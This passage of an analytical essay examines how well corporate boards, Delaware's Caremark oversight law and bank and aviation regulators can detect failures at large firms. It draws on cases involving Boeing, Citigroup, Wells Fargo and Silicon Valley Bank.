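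The economists Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied this trade-off in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), using the American rules that followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. These rules forced some companies to add outside directors, while others already had enough. Simply comparing boards with many and few outsiders would be misleading, because companies choose their directors and may appoint outsiders in response to trouble.

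"When Are Outside Directors Effective?" (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) found that companies performed better after adding outside directors if information about the company was easy to get, and worse if it was hard to get. The paper judged this by looking at stock analysts, who also study companies from outside. If few analysts follow a company, or their profit forecasts disagree or turn out badly wrong, an outside director will probably find the company hard to understand too.

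Dozens of analysts follow each of the largest companies, so by this measure those companies should suit outside directors well. But analysts mainly forecast profits, and they followed Wells Fargo closely throughout the years when its staff were opening unwanted accounts. The study measured companies' ordinary performance, so it shows that outsiders can help where a firm's business is easy to follow from outside, but not that they will notice a serious failure that insiders are hiding.

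### The Caremark duty

Many large American companies, including JPMorganChase and Boeing, are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's judges decide what their directors owe them. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen reviewed the settlement of a shareholder suit over Caremark, a health-care company that had paid heavy penalties for illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting lawbreaking to them. Lawyers now call this the Caremark duty. Ervine (2026), in *Duty of Oversight*, quotes Allen's remark that a claim under it is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win.

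Directors can breach the duty by never setting up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then deliberately ignoring it or the clear warnings ("red flags") it produces. In either case shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness, is not enough (Zurn 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

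Suppose a director receives a report showing that a factory is skipping inspections that the law requires. Missing this by reading too fast is careless, but noticing it and keeping quiet because inspections would delay sales is bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and its judges treat bad faith as a form of disloyalty.

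Judges also distinguish business risk from legal risk. They presume that directors who took a commercial risk did so honestly and with care, because a court looking back at a loss can rarely tell a bad decision from an unlucky one. Directors have no such freedom to let the company break the law. The size of the London Whale's bets was a business risk, but the false prices that hid the losses were a legal one. A bank's directors could therefore let lawful bets ruin it with little fear of a Caremark claim. In a 2022 ruling that Zurn cites, the judge knew of no Delaware case that had held directors liable for failing to monitor business risk alone, and could imagine one only in extreme circumstances.

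### Five cases

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Because the decision to sue normally belongs to the board, the shareholders must first persuade a judge that most of the directors could not decide impartially, usually because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. At this stage the judge generally takes the shareholders' version of the facts as true. None of the rulings in the table followed a trial, so "allowed" means only that the claim could continue.

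| Case | What went wrong | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) | Listeria from Blue Bell's ice cream factories killed three people | Claim allowed |
| Boeing (2021) | Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people | Claim allowed, then settled for $237.5 million and reforms |
| Teligent (September 2025) | A drug maker went bankrupt after repeated warnings from its regulator | Reporting-system claim allowed, red-flags claim dismissed |
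| eXp (January 2026) | Estate agents allegedly drugged and assaulted women at company events | Most of the suit allowed |
| Boeing (August 2026) | A panel blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries | Dismissed |

Blue Bell made only ice cream, so few things mattered more to it than food safety. Yet its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no procedure for managers to report concerns to it, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019). Managers had seen signs of possible contamination before the listeria outbreak but had given the directors only the favourable information. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the central ruling, that a judge may infer bad faith if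 a board has made "no efforts to make sure it is informed" about a compliance issue critical to the business. The directors had to arrange for someone to tell them about listeria, but they did not need to know about it already.

Boeing's board had a similar gap before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, with no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular reports on it, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the judge also let shareholders argue that the directors had ignored a red flag, the first crash. Under the settlement, Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise, and appointed different people as chief executive and chair.

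At Teligent, managers chose which news reached the board. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States, sent the company several warning letters between 2016 and 2021. Directors heard about letters, but the chief executive told them he expected no effect on future approvals. According to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled that a practice that lets managers "elect to report (or not)" on a central risk does not meet the basic requirement. She dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags, because they did not seem to have grasped how serious the letters were. She let the claims against the chief executive and one other officer continue, because they may have known how serious the letters were and failed to tell the board.

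Unusually, the plaintiff was an administrator appointed in the bankruptcy who had taken over the suit, so he had the company's emails and did not have to show that the board was too compromised to sue. Ordinary shareholders can ask only for certain company records, which mostly show what managers chose to put before the board.

The directors of eXp, a property company, allegedly received reports that some of its top agents had drugged and assaulted women. The plaintiffs also accuse directors of covering up the allegations and retaliating against a whistleblower (The D&O Diary, 2026). McCormick found it reasonable to infer that the board "effectively did nothing", according to *EXp Brass Can't Shake Claims It Ignored Sexual Misconduct* (Jarvis, 2026). She has not decided whether the allegations are true.

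Boeing's second case began on January 5, 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines jet. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To reach them, Boeing workers removed four bolts and opened the plug. Nobody working that day had experience opening or closing one. They replaced the rivets, left out the bolts, and closed the plug without an inspection or any record that they had opened it.

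By then Boeing's board had the reporting system it had lacked in 2018. Directors discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The new committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on debris left inside aircraft, lost tools, defective parts from Spirit, and alleged interference with the employees who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf. The shareholders, three public pension funds, listed 95 pages of such reports and argued that nearly all were red flags.

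Morgan Zurn, who had also allowed the earlier Boeing claim, dismissed this one on August 13, 2026. In her account, a report is a red flag only if it reaches the directors, concerns the sort of misconduct that led to the harm, and shows so clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster that ignoring it implies they consciously disregarded their duty. She regarded the inexperienced workforce as a business risk. She found no sign that the debris or lost tools had contributed to the accident. The directors knew that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent Boeing formal notices, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about.

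The most troubling reports concerned "stamping", in which an employee certifies that a manufacturing step is complete. Some employees were doing this incorrectly. Managers told the board's committees about training, new tools and simpler instructions. In 2023 they reported that the problem had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn treated this as a risk that management was working on and that did not require the board to step in.

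The ruling on bad faith is convincing, since directors who discuss a problem for three years are hardly pretending that it doesn't exist. Those discussions are weaker evidence that the oversight was good. The workers who opened the door plug made no record of it, which the court treated as a separate problem from the stamping of false records. But both failures meant that Boeing's paperwork did not show what had happened to an aircraft. After three years without improvement, a director could have concluded that the factory's records were unreliable and asked for independent checks, without knowing what a door plug was. In 2024 an FAA audit of Boeing and Spirit found 97 alleged breaches of the agency's requirements.

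Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, contrast the ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. In that case, McCormick accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. She also accepted that the directors might have acted in bad faith even though they were addressing the problem, because they had let an illegal practice continue for a year and a half while they looked for ways to replace the revenue. Yim and colleagues think the cases differ because nothing suggested that Boeing's directors had chosen to keep breaking the law.

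### The case for the standard and the case against it

None of the rulings in these cases depended on whether the directors understood how the company made its product. Delaware law requires a working channel that brings bad news to the board, and an honest response to that news. This is a lower standard than supervisory understanding, because a board can meet it and still miss a serious failure.

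The strongest reason for the law to ask so little of directors is that a stricter rule might leave them knowing less. If shareholders could use every frank report as evidence against the directors who received it, lawyers would advise boards to ask for fewer reports, and managers would write blander ones. Zurn had this in mind when she wrote that the shareholders' theory risked turning Boeing's thorough reporting from "a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She also agreed with the defendants that red flags would lose their meaning if everything counted as one.

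Hindsight is another reason, since after a disaster some old report will always seem to have predicted it. Nelles, Traps and colleagues argue in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that courts should not second-guess directors who made honest judgements about such reports. They are lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, which represents Boeing and its directors. Wachtell Lipton, another law firm, makes much the same argument in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Most published comment on these cases comes from law firms that advise companies, so their praise for the ruling is weak evidence of its merits.

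Critics can reply that Boeing had already had two fatal crashes, paid a large settlement and promised reform. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) sets out the argument that such a company should face stiffer liability when it fails again. The argument has some appeal, because a board that has learned how badly its factories can fail has less excuse for patience. But the crashes involved the aircraft's software and design, while the door plug was an assembly-line mistake. Zurn kept the same test of bad faith for both.

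A more general objection is that the standard gives boards credit for keeping records. Debevoise advises boards to note each risk, its diagnosis, who is responsible for it and what the response was, and thinks such notes helped Boeing's directors. This is good advice, since writing down who must fix a problem makes it more likely that someone will. But a board can produce the same notes without pressing managers on anything, and a judge who reads them years later may not be able to tell the difference.

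In the Teligent ruling, the directors' ignorance helped them against the claim that they had ignored red flags, but it also supported the claim that they had no reporting system. These two findings are consistent, because a director cannot consciously disregard a warning she never understood. Boards gain nothing by staying ignorant as long as judges enforce the requirement to have a reporting system. Ignorance would be a good defence if judges let a committee that met but asked no questions satisfy that requirement.

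Defenders of the standard can also say that private lawsuits are only one way to discipline a company. After the door plug accident, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month, which probably worried the board more than the lawsuit did. Delaware also competes with other states for companies, and the law firm Skadden notes that those states have been trying to persuade companies to move by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. A tougher rule might therefore lead companies to leave, leaving some shareholders with less protection than they have now. This is a practical argument for leniency, but it doesn't show that lenient rules produce better oversight.

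Bad faith seems a reasonable test for whether a part-time director should personally pay damages. But it is a poor guide to whether a board can govern, because directors may act in good faith while a serious problem goes uncorrected for years.

### Proposals for better boards

After the 2008 crisis many people blamed bank directors who did not understand banking. In 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that the largest banking groups must have a risk committee with at least one member experienced in managing the risks of large, complex financial firms. But Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did much worse during it. This is discouraging, because expertise should help a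 director see through a reassuring explanation.

The experts may have understood the risks and welcomed them, because those banks had done slightly better before the crisis and shareholders had shared in the gains. If so, more knowledge would not have given them a reason to object. The study also does not rule out that banks planning to take risks sought out directors who knew the business. Boeing's experience also suggests that expertise may not be enough, though it is a single case. Its safety committee had ample expertise in engineering, manufacturing and safety, but the stamping problem continued.

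Another proposal is to limit how many boards a director may join. Spencer Stuart found that 86 per cent of S&P 500 boards already had some limit in 2025, up from 77 per cent a decade earlier. It also found that no independent director sat on five public boards, compared with 89 in 2015. But the average number of boards per independent director stayed at 2.1, so the limits have mainly affected the few directors who sat on many boards.

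In *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (2018), Roie Hauser studied mergers that abolished an entire board, so each of its directors lost a post. The other companies those directors served became more profitable afterwards. This is good evidence that a director's time is worth something, because the directors had not chosen to leave. If a director left one of her two boards and gave all the time to the other, she would have about 600 hours a year for it, or twelve hours a week. She could read every page of the board pack, but the executives would still have written it. The extra time would help her more if she spent some of it with people the executives had not chosen.

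Having time and expertise doesn't settle which job a board should do. Geraldine Cullen and Niamh Brennan found that boards cannot control, monitor and oversee all at once, although people often use the three words interchangeably. In ordinary usage, controlling means making or approving decisions, monitoring means checking work as it goes on, and overseeing means judging whether the arrangements for both are good enough. A board that controls and monitors uses up its limited time and comes to share responsibility for what it is supposed to judge. In October 2023, for example, Boeing's directors approved a $100 million investment in Spirit, the supplier whose defects they were following through management's reports. The investment may have been wise, but it gave them a stake in believing that Spirit would improve.

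In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson made a more radical proposal, that companies be allowed to hire a professional firm as their board, much as they hire an accounting firm as their auditor. The firm could employ full-time analysts, specialists and investigators, and its reputation with other clients would suffer if it missed a scandal. Delaware law doesn't allow this because it requires every director to be a human being, so there is little direct evidence of how such boards would perform at large public companies.

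Audit firms, the closest comparison, bring far more hours and skill to a company's accounts than any committee of directors could. But the company pays them and may drop an auditor who is too difficult, so they have an agency problem of their own. A professional board would have the same reason to keep managers happy unless shareholders alone could hire and dismiss it. It could at least assign controlling, monitoring and overseeing to different people. Its partners would then depend on reports from their own staff, who would have less reason than the company's executives to hide bad news.

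## What regulators can learn about a firm

Bank examiners depend much less than directors do on papers that executives write. They are public officials who work inside the largest banks all year, and the law lets them see almost any record and question almost any employee. They also have no career at the bank to protect. If any outsiders can learn enough about a very large firm to help govern it, examiners should be able to, so their failures are stronger evidence than a board's that outsiders cannot.

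### What examiners can demand

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. According to press reports in 2012, roughly 110 worked inside JPMorgan Chase. If the same number worked there now, each for 1,800 hours a year, that would come to about 200,000 hours. This is more than sixty times the hours that the bank's ten outside directors have, but only one hour for every 2,900 that employees work.

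Examiners therefore have to choose a subject, such as how the bank values its derivatives. They test a sample of the work and write up the weaknesses they find. A weakness that the bank must fix is called a "matter requiring attention", and the Federal Reserve has a more urgent version, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Both are confidential, so shareholders usually do not know about them.

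The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a manual for its staff, explains how such a finding can become a consent order, a binding public order that the bank and its regulator agree to. An examiner can issue a finding for a substantive breach of banking law. He can also issue one for a practice that falls short of generally accepted standards of prudence and has materially harmed the bank's finances, or "could reasonably be expected to". The bank plans and carries out a repair.

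If the bank doesn't fix the problem in time, the OCC can ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, which usually stays private. The next stage is a cease-and-desist order, which the OCC can issue if the bank has broken the law, or if harm has already happened or is likely, not just reasonably expected. If the bank's board agrees to the order, it becomes a consent order. The order sets out the facts, what the bank must do and the deadlines. Federal courts can enforce it, a breach can lead to fines, and a wilful breach is grounds for the government to take over the bank. The OCC may skip stages when it sees a reason to.

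The regulator needs to know that something is wrong, though not how to repair it. To find out, he often relies on figures the bank has calculated. The most important figure is probably total risk-weighted assets, because the bank's capital requirement depends on it. Examiners cannot recalculate millions of trades, so they check the bank's method and a sample of its results.

This can leave a regulator badly informed for years. Portfolio's *Jelentős bírságot kapott a Citigroup a britektől* (2019), a Hungarian news report, describes a fine imposed on Citigroup by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. From June 2014 to the end of 2018, Citigroup's British operations sent the regulator incomplete or inaccurate returns, so it lacked an accurate picture of their capital and liquidity (how easily they could raise cash). Citigroup had employed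 too few people to get the returns right. In America, the Senate inquiry into the London Whale found that JPMorgan Chase left the results of the portfolio involved out of routine reports to the OCC in early 2012, and that the OCC did not challenge the omission.

### Too big to manage

Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, came close to agreeing with the sceptic in *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage* (January 2023). He noted that the assets of the five largest American banks had grown from about $3 trillion to more than $12 trillion in twenty years. He argued that a bank can become so big and complex that its controls fail too often even under good managers. In his view, hiring new executives or more risk staff then does little, and the remedy is to simplify the bank by selling parts of it.

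He gave five warning signs. The most original is about percentages. Suppose an error affects 100,000 of a bank's 10 million customers, and the bank's rule is that executives hear of anything affecting at least 1 per cent. The bank then merges with another of the same size. The error now affects 0.5 per cent of customers and no longer reaches the executives, though just as many people have lost money. Wells Fargo's leaders made much the same mistake of relying on percentages when they took comfort from firing "only" 1 per cent of a division's staff each year.

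Large banks are also quick to blame bad apples. A firm with 200,000 employees certainly has some, but in Hsu's experience most nasty surprises had several causes. He wanted a bank to presume that the same weakness existed elsewhere and to make its other units show that it didn't.

His next sign was that examiners keep finding more problems than the bank's own staff do. Banks speak of three lines of defence, meaning the business units that take risks, the risk managers who watch them, and the internal auditors who check both. A bank that needs examiners as a fourth line is relying on outsiders to learn what is happening inside it. Regulators can measure this sign by counting how many problems each side found first.

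The remaining signs were contempt for examiners and hurried mergers. Hsu had seen executives roll their eyes at the idea that an official could know more about their bank than they did. He replied that examiners see many banks over many years, which no single bank can do. Even an examiner who knows less about a bank than its managers can supervise it usefully, because the examiner may know more about how banks go wrong. Hurried mergers are dangerous because banks that combine their computer systems often have to fill the gaps by hand.

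Hsu proposed four steps, each of which a bank reaches by failing at the one before:

1. A confidential finding, with time to fix the weakness.
2. A public consent order, often with a fine.
3. Limits on growth, on certain activities, or on payments to shareholders.
4. A forced sale of businesses.

He thought the last step was practical because the biggest banks must already list in their living wills businesses they could sell quickly. His test of whether a bank is too big to manage is whether it repeatedly fails to fix what regulators have told it to fix. The steps give the bank several chances and a strong motive to comply, so continued failure is presumptive evidence that it has become too big to manage.

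This test is attractive because a regulator can apply it with only supervisory understanding, without knowing why the repairs fail. This is also the test's weakness, because a bank may fail to repair itself for reasons that have nothing to do with size.

Keith Noreika, a former acting head of the same agency, objected that the issue is complexity, not size, because some large firms are simple to run and some smaller ones are not, according to Starling Insights' *What Does “Too Big To Manage” Mean For Banks?* He also argued that dismissing problems as immaterial, or treating regulators with contempt, reflects a bank's managers and not its size. He therefore thought Hsu's ladder should have included a step for removing the directors and executives responsible.

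Noreika is right that the signs don't separate the two explanations. Hsu wrote of banks "unable or unwilling" to make repairs, and only inability suggests that a bank is unmanageable. But at least two of the signs depend partly on size. A problem that stays below a percentage threshold can affect more people at a larger bank, whoever runs it, and the executives there have no more time. Regulators could tell the explanations apart by changing the managers first. If several competent teams in a row failed at the same bank, its size or complexity would be the more likely cause. But this would take perhaps ten years, and Hsu worried about the harm to customers in the meantime. Neither man compared the failure rates of large and small banks. The study of banking groups that diversified after the 1990s suggests that complexity brings more operational losses, but not that it makes a bank impossible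 to run.

### What became of the policy

In May 2023, the OCC added part of Hsu's approach to its manual as an appendix on "persistent weaknesses", aimed at larger and more complex banks (OCC, 2023). According to the ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' trade publication, such weaknesses could include poor ratings for more than three years, failure to carry out everything in an enforcement order on time, and several orders at once.

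Hsu left office in February 2025. On August 27, 2026 the OCC (2026) deleted the appendix. It also narrowed what examiners may raise as a finding, under a rule it issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners can still mention a lesser weakness as a "supervisory observation", but the bank need not act on it or tell its board, and the examiners may not track whether it responds. A bank can now get out of an enforcement order by meeting the order's essential requirements, even if it has missed minor ones. The OCC kept the principle of gradual escalation and still holds large or complex banks to higher expectations. It could in theory take all four of Hsu's steps, but it no longer publishes a presumption that repeated failure leads to them.

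Jonathan Gould, the agency's new head, explained in an OCC statement (2026) that he wants examiners to focus more on material financial risks and substantive breaches of law, and less on policies, processes and documentation. The FDIC followed on December 2 with similar guidance for its consumer examiners. National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026) reports that a violation must now cost customers more than $50,000 in total to rank as highly severe, up from $10,000.

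In November 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners not to check for themselves whether a bank had fixed a weakness unless the bank's internal audit was rated unsatisfactory. It also told them not to keep a finding open just to see whether a fix lasted. The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) keeps the ban on duplicate checks but adds exceptions. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach to Supervision*, on the day the original principles came out, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's previous head of supervision, gave a speech that amounted to a dissent.

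There is a good case for the narrower approach, because examiners have one hour for every few thousand hours of work, and an hour spent on the wording of a policy can't be spent on a balance sheet. But many serious failures start in processes. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that regulators fined American Express in October 2026 over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion of possibly illicit activity over about ten years. Such lapses break the law, so examiners can still raise them under the new standard even if they don't endanger a bank's finances, but only once they can show a violation. Before then, the only visible sign may be a weak process.

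### Citigroup tries to know itself

Citigroup's last six years show what a bank must do to learn about itself when regulators force it to. In October 2020, two months after the mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders, the OCC and the Federal Reserve each issued a consent order against the bank, and the bank paid a $400 million fine. The payment drew attention to older problems. The OCC found that for several years the bank had lacked risk management, internal controls and "data governance" suited to its size and complexity. Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

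What a firm's leaders can know about it depends on its data governance. Suppose a bank's large customer is about to go bankrupt, and the chief executive asks how much the bank could lose. The customer may have a loan in New York, derivatives in London and an overdraft in Singapore, each in a different computer system and perhaps under a slightly different name. Someone can add up the three figures, but if the total looks odd, the chief executive can't check it unless someone can trace it back to the accounts it came from.

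In July 2024 the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) fined Citigroup another $75 million because it had not made enough lasting progress. The bank also still had no process for monitoring how poor data affected its reports to regulators. A Federal Reserve penalty brought the 2024 fines to about $136 million. The OCC also amended its original order. According to Schroeder, a Reuters reporter, the bank now had to show that it was devoting enough resources to the repairs, or the OCC might limit its dividends. This was only a conditional version of Hsu's third step, although he was still running the OCC.

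The OCC lifted the amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in force. Citi (2025) responded that most of its repair programmes were "at or nearly at target-state". Its chief financial officer, however, said in American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* that data for regulatory reports still needed the most work.

Bautzer and Anand reported for Reuters in October 2026 that Citigroup had spent $3.3 billion on its "transformation" in 2025, about a quarter of its 2024 profit. Jane Fraser, the chief executive, said that about 90 per cent of the required work was done. But in the summer of 2026 the bank's internal auditors had rejected a version of the work on data tracing, the ability to follow a combined figure back to its source. Citigroup planned to send regulators a complete audit by the end of the year or early in 2027. Both agencies would then have to agree to lift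 the orders, and the Federal Reserve's board would have to vote on it.

In November a new error became public. Citigroup's London securities business had understated its risk-weighted assets by about $35 billion. Reuters' *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades* reports that the business had used an internal model on types of trade that regulators had not approved it for. Világgazdaság's *Itt az évtized botránya?* (2026), drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that an employee raised the alarm. The parent bank put $3 billion of capital into the subsidiary, and at least two managing directors responsible for reporting to regulators lost their jobs. Reuters' *Citigroup's UK risk officer Manjira Sen-Gosain steps down amid regulatory scrutiny* (2026) reports that the subsidiary's chief risk officer left that role on November 3, but does not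 give a reason. Citigroup said it had found and fixed the problem over the summer, and that the subsidiary had met its minimum requirements throughout.

The error illustrates Hsu's point about percentages. It came to less than 3 per cent of the group's risk-weighted assets but about 20 per cent of the subsidiary's. The second figure matters more to a firm that trades with the subsidiary, because that firm depends first on the subsidiary's own capital.

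Citigroup can fairly be criticised for still reporting a basic number wrongly after six years and many billions of dollars, in the country where a regulator had already fined it for inaccurate returns. But the bank's own staff caught the error, and its own auditors turned down the data-tracing work. Under Hsu's third sign, both count in its favour. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from OFSI, the British Treasury office that enforces sanctions, shows a similar pattern. OFSI fined Citibank's London branch £4.7 million in August 2026 for breaches that mostly followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Most of the breaches came to light because the bank reported them.

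It is therefore hard to judge the bank by the number of errors in the news, because a bank that looks harder for errors finds more. A better measure would be how long each error lasted before someone caught it, but Citigroup has not said how long the London business used the wrong model.

The case also bears on the Federal Reserve's decision to rely on internal audit. Citigroup's auditors were strict in the summer of 2026, when both agencies were watching and the bank badly wanted its repairs to pass inspection. One of Reuters' sources said that rigorous audits would help the bank avoid deeper checks by the regulators. It is less clear whether the auditors would stay as strict once the orders were lifted.

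### The cap on Wells Fargo

Regulators did take Hsu's third step with Wells Fargo. In February 2018, after the scandal over unauthorised accounts, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the approximately $1.95 trillion of assets it held at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years later. Over the same period, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion.

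| | Wells Fargo | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the orders | Accounts that customers had not asked for | Long-standing weaknesses in controls and data, exposed by the Revlon payment |
| Limit on growth | A cap on total assets | No cap, but closer scrutiny of any expansion |
| Duration | February 2018 to June 2025 | October 2020 onwards, still in force in November 2026 |
| Chief executive during most of the repair | An outsider, from 2019 | A long-serving insider, from 2021 |

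A cap on a bank's assets is well suited to a regulator who cannot see everything. A fine costs the bank once and may look like a business expense, but a cap costs more every year that the bank delays. The regulator only needs to measure the bank's total assets, and a bank cannot easily hide a few hundred billion dollars. He doesn't need to work out the right size of the penalty or how to fix the bank. The cap also stops the bank from adding new problems while it repairs the old ones.

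But the bank was slow to improve. In September 2021 the OCC fined Wells Fargo $250 million for inadequate progress on an earlier order, and in December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and accounts. The cap also affected people who had done nothing wrong. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

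By Hsu's test, Wells Fargo would have looked unmanageable in 2022, since it kept missing deadlines and committing new breaches. Three years later it satisfied the Federal Reserve without a forced sale. Either the test wrongly classes some banks as unmanageable, or the cap did what Hsu hoped his ladder would do. Noreika could credit the recovery to the bank's new chief executive and the replacement of much of its leadership. Hsu could reply that the bank had also become simpler, having sold its asset-management and corporate-trust businesses and cut tens of thousands of jobs. We can't tell from one bank which change mattered, because they happened together. The Federal Reserve also lifted the cap when supervision was becoming more lenient generally, which may have influenced the decision, though the bank had been working towards it for years.

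Citigroup has had no cap but has made some of the same changes voluntarily. Since 2021 Fraser has been withdrawing the bank from consumer banking in fourteen markets outside the United States. Citigroup's consent orders do not forbid acquisitions, though they bring closer scrutiny. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren told the bank that its size and record should make it reconsider a major acquisition, according to Law360's *Citi Should Be Shrinking, Not Shopping, Sen. Warren Says*.

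### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervision failed differently at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, where officials had most of the information they needed. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rise, old bonds lose value because buyers can get a better return on new ones. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year loses about a fifth of its price if new ones pay 4 per cent. A bank that doesn't have to sell its bonds can wait to be repaid, but this bank's customers could withdraw their money quickly. According to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to companies that shared the same investors.

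On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, so regulators closed it on March 10.

The Federal Reserve reported that its examiners had issued 54 findings on Silicon Valley Bank since 2019 and that 31 were still open at the end of 2022, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the collapse a "textbook case of mismanagement" and blamed senior managers, the board and its own supervisors, in that order, saying the supervisors had not been forceful enough. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that supervisors had not lowered the bank's overall rating until August 2022, despite the weaknesses they had identified, and that their style of supervision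 had not kept up as the bank grew and became more complex. They also began work on an enforcement action in August 2022, but it was still unfinished when the bank failed seven months later, according to a report by Congress's auditors cited in News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

Reviewers disagree about why the supervisors waited. In his 2023 review, Barr partly blamed looser rules that followed a 2018 law and a change in supervisory culture under Randal Quarles, who ran supervision until October 2021. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling and released its first findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), the reviewers found that staff knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March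 2022. They blamed confusion about who had the authority to decide and a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. They also found that neither the 2018 changes nor any order from Quarles had caused the delay.

This account has some problems. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers had already objected that Starling seemed closely connected to Quarles, and Warren said the findings appeared to "rewrite history". Kyle Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, wrote that the preliminary report mostly reassessed the three earlier government reviews.

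But older evidence supports part of it. In 2011 the inspector general studied 35 failed banks that the Federal Reserve had supervised, and concluded that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time to make the boards respond. The Federal Reserve itself noted this parallel in 2023. Those failures happened between 2009 and 2011, so Quarles cannot have caused the hesitation, though he could have made it worse. The two explanations are therefore compatible.

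An examiner has understandable reasons to hesitate. If he acts and is wrong, the bank will complain, and his superiors will know who was responsible. If he waits for more evidence and the bank fails, the blame falls on a whole institution. Bowman has since required monthly reports that let examiners take their concerns directly to senior supervisors. She also plans to have five regions run supervision instead of the current twelve districts, according to The Legal 500's *Restructuring Of Federal Reserve’s Supervisory Function Announced In Speech* (2026). The monthly reports are a sensible repair because warnings pass through fewer levels.

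In an October speech, Bowman added that none of the 54 findings had dealt with the bank's core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This seems too strong, because the 2023 review describes several findings from November 2021 about how the bank tested and planned for a loss of funding. She may have meant that these findings demanded better planning without requiring the bank to reduce the risk itself, which would be a fair criticism.

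Her broader lesson is that supervisors can be busy and still miss what matters, so they should issue fewer findings on more important subjects. The bank failed despite 54 findings, which supports her view. But her own reviewers described examiners who waited until they were certain before acting, and having to show that a weakness could materially harm the bank may encourage them to wait longer. Such harm would probably have been hard to show in March 2022, when the bank was profitable, its customers were loyal, and interest rates had only just begun to rise.

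This case is awkward for the sceptic because the supervisors were neither ignorant nor deceived. The bank published the fall in the value of its bonds and its share of uninsured deposits, and those two figures would have been enough to show the danger. By the standard of supervisory understanding, the supervisors could notice the failure in time, but they did not get it corrected.

### The 737 MAX

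Aviation regulators lack expertise as well as time. An aircraft has millions of parts, and the people who know most about a new design usually work for its maker. The FAA has therefore long let manufacturers' employees do some of its work. About 1,500 Boeing employees could check parts of a design and certify on the FAA's behalf that those parts met its rules. Boeing paid their salaries, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

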